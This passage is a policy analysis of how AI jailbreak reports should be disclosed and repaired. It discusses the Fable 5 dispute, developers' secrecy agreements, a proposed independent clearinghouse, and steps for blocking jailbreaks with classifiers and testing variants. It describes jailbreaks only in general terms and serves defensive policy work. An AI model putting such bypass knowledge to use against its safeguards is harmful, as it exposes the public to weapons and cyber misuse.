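Developers have a good reason to keep an unfixed jailbreak secret, since publishing it would reveal it to attackers. If the jailbreak produced information about weapons, some of the danger remains after the fix, because anyone who has the answers can still use them. A detailed rubric might itself be dangerous if it listed what a correct answer about a nerve agent had to contain.

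These reasons don't justify everything in the current agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they would let researchers warn governments and other affected developers, and describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Software researchers long followed a similar practice. They kept a flaw confidential for a few months while the maker repaired it, could tell other affected parties privately, and then published.

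Anthropic already allows most of this for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. After the suspension, it opened a reporting programme without a secrecy agreement. Anyone can submit a jailbreak, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this programme and the one for weapons to political pressure. Anthropic could argue that leaked weapons instructions are harder to recover from than a leaked software flaw. That would justify hiding the answers, but not preventing a researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

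Google gives a different reason for handling jailbreaks outside its bounty programme, saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but gets no acknowledgement and cannot describe the method that produced it. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warns that it may take no action.

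Google may be right that making a model itself more robust takes years, but a company can often block a particular kind of attack much sooner with a classifier. Even when it can't, learning about a dangerous method early lets it watch for people using it.

### Government or a clearinghouse?

A government has no product to protect, and its intelligence agencies may know whether hostile groups are using a technique. It can also force a company to act, but the Fable 5 case shows the drawbacks of relying on that power. Kessler told Congress that his bureau hadn't consulted other departments the way it would for a licence application, and that the rules didn't require it to. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't designed those powers for AI systems that the public uses online.

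Members of both parties criticised the process. A congressional letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) described the order as a significant new use of export controls with important implications for the whole US AI industry. At the July hearing, Democrat Gregory Meeks objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies, and Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more security.

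Personal relations also seem to have influenced the outcome. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, a better attitude might be enough. But the harm a jailbreak causes depends partly on how quickly a company responds, not on how polite it is. Companies may also share less if they think a report could lead to a 90-minute ultimatum. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government.

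Testing before release would make such emergencies less likely. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has since promised early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and staff to work with government testers. But governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own teams tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its launch, and Amazon still found something afterwards. Someone will therefore always have to judge reports that come in after release.

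Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, check who was submitting them, and grade every report against one public standard. Outside specialists would verify dangerous answers. The clearinghouse would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time and give the developers a deadline to fix the problem. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund financed by the developers, and release figures on how often jailbreaks occur in each model and how long each fix takes.

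Their model is CERT/CC, a security centre that has done much of this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's process, so researchers already have a neutral channel. But FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and it works only if developers choose to respond.

A clearinghouse would have its own weaknesses. Its collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves, and its dependence on developers' money could make it reluctant to offend them. It would also need access to each company's latest model and to people who could judge answers about both pathogens and software.

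Even so, it seems the best candidate for establishing the facts. In the Fable 5 dispute, it could have run Amazon's task on other models and given the government and Anthropic the same results, perhaps within days. It shouldn't decide when to take a model offline, because that decision means weighing national security against losses to millions of users. A legislature could set the threshold for that decision in advance, and Anthropic wants the law to include a process for blocking unsafe releases. The developer would still be responsible for the fix, since only the developer can change the safeguards on its own computers.

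### From report to repair

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has five main things to do.

1. **Confirm it.** Testers reproduce the technique on the current version of the model and measure how often it works. They also try the same task on other models, which will show whether the jailbreak adds anything.
2. **Rate it.** The developer decides how urgent the repair is. Anthropic now has the CJS scale for this, but only for cyber jailbreaks.
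3. **Block it.** The quickest method is usually to retrain a classifier on examples of the technique, which doesn't require any change to the model.
4. **Check variants.** Testers reword the technique, translate it and combine it with others, using versions that the classifier didn't see in training. They also check how many more harmless requests it now blocks.
5. **Inform others.** Other developers may have the same weakness. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing.

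The fourth step determines how far to trust the repair. If testers try 300 new variants and the classifier blocks them all, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such variants would get through. This result applies only to variants like those tested. An attacker may think of other kinds, so it helps to have outsiders write some of the test variants.

Developers can train the classifier on a few real attacks and many variations written by a language model. Researchers reported early results with this approach in 2024, on models that are now out of date. Anthropic's 2025 test is better evidence, because a classifier retrained in under an hour stopped nearly all later attacks. This result supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply to Google that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples. The test doesn't show that every class can be blocked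 this quickly, particularly where harmful requests look almost identical to harmless ones.

The Amazon jailbreak was one of those difficult cases. Anthropic was negotiating with the government while it worked on the repair, so the delay of more than two weeks is weak evidence of how long the training took.

### What anyone has promised

Anthropic has publicly promised to begin deploying preliminary safeguards immediately after confirming that a cyber jailbreak is in the most severe category. It doesn't say how long the confirmation or the full repair may take. In FAR.AI's experience, developers in general set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

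Anthropic's promised response time starts only when Anthropic itself confirms a jailbreak's severity, so it could take three weeks to confirm the severity, respond an hour later, and still keep the promise. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A stronger promise would measure response time from when the report arrives, limit how long confirmation can take, and cover jailbreaks that could do such damage even if no one has used them yet.

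Starting with a crude safeguard makes sense when the harm is large enough. Suppose a precise classifier takes 14 days to build, while a crude filter is ready after one day. The filter stops 90% of the harm, but it blocks harmless requests worth $20,000 a day until the precise classifier replaces it.

| Harm per day without a fix | Total cost of waiting 14 days | Total cost with the crude filter after one day |
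|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.4 million | $490,000 |
| $20,000 | $280,000 | $306,000 |

The crude filter saves more than it costs users only if the jailbreak does more than about $22,000 of harm a day. A single deadline for all jailbreaks would therefore be a mistake. CISA already gives US agencies three days to fix the most urgent software flaws and lets them leave other flaws until the next upgrade. A similar schedule for jailbreaks could set one deadline for a temporary block and a later one for the precise repair.

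Nobody outside the companies can yet say which deadlines would be realistic. If a clearinghouse published the time from report to repair for each model, regulators could base their deadlines on what the fastest developers already achieve.
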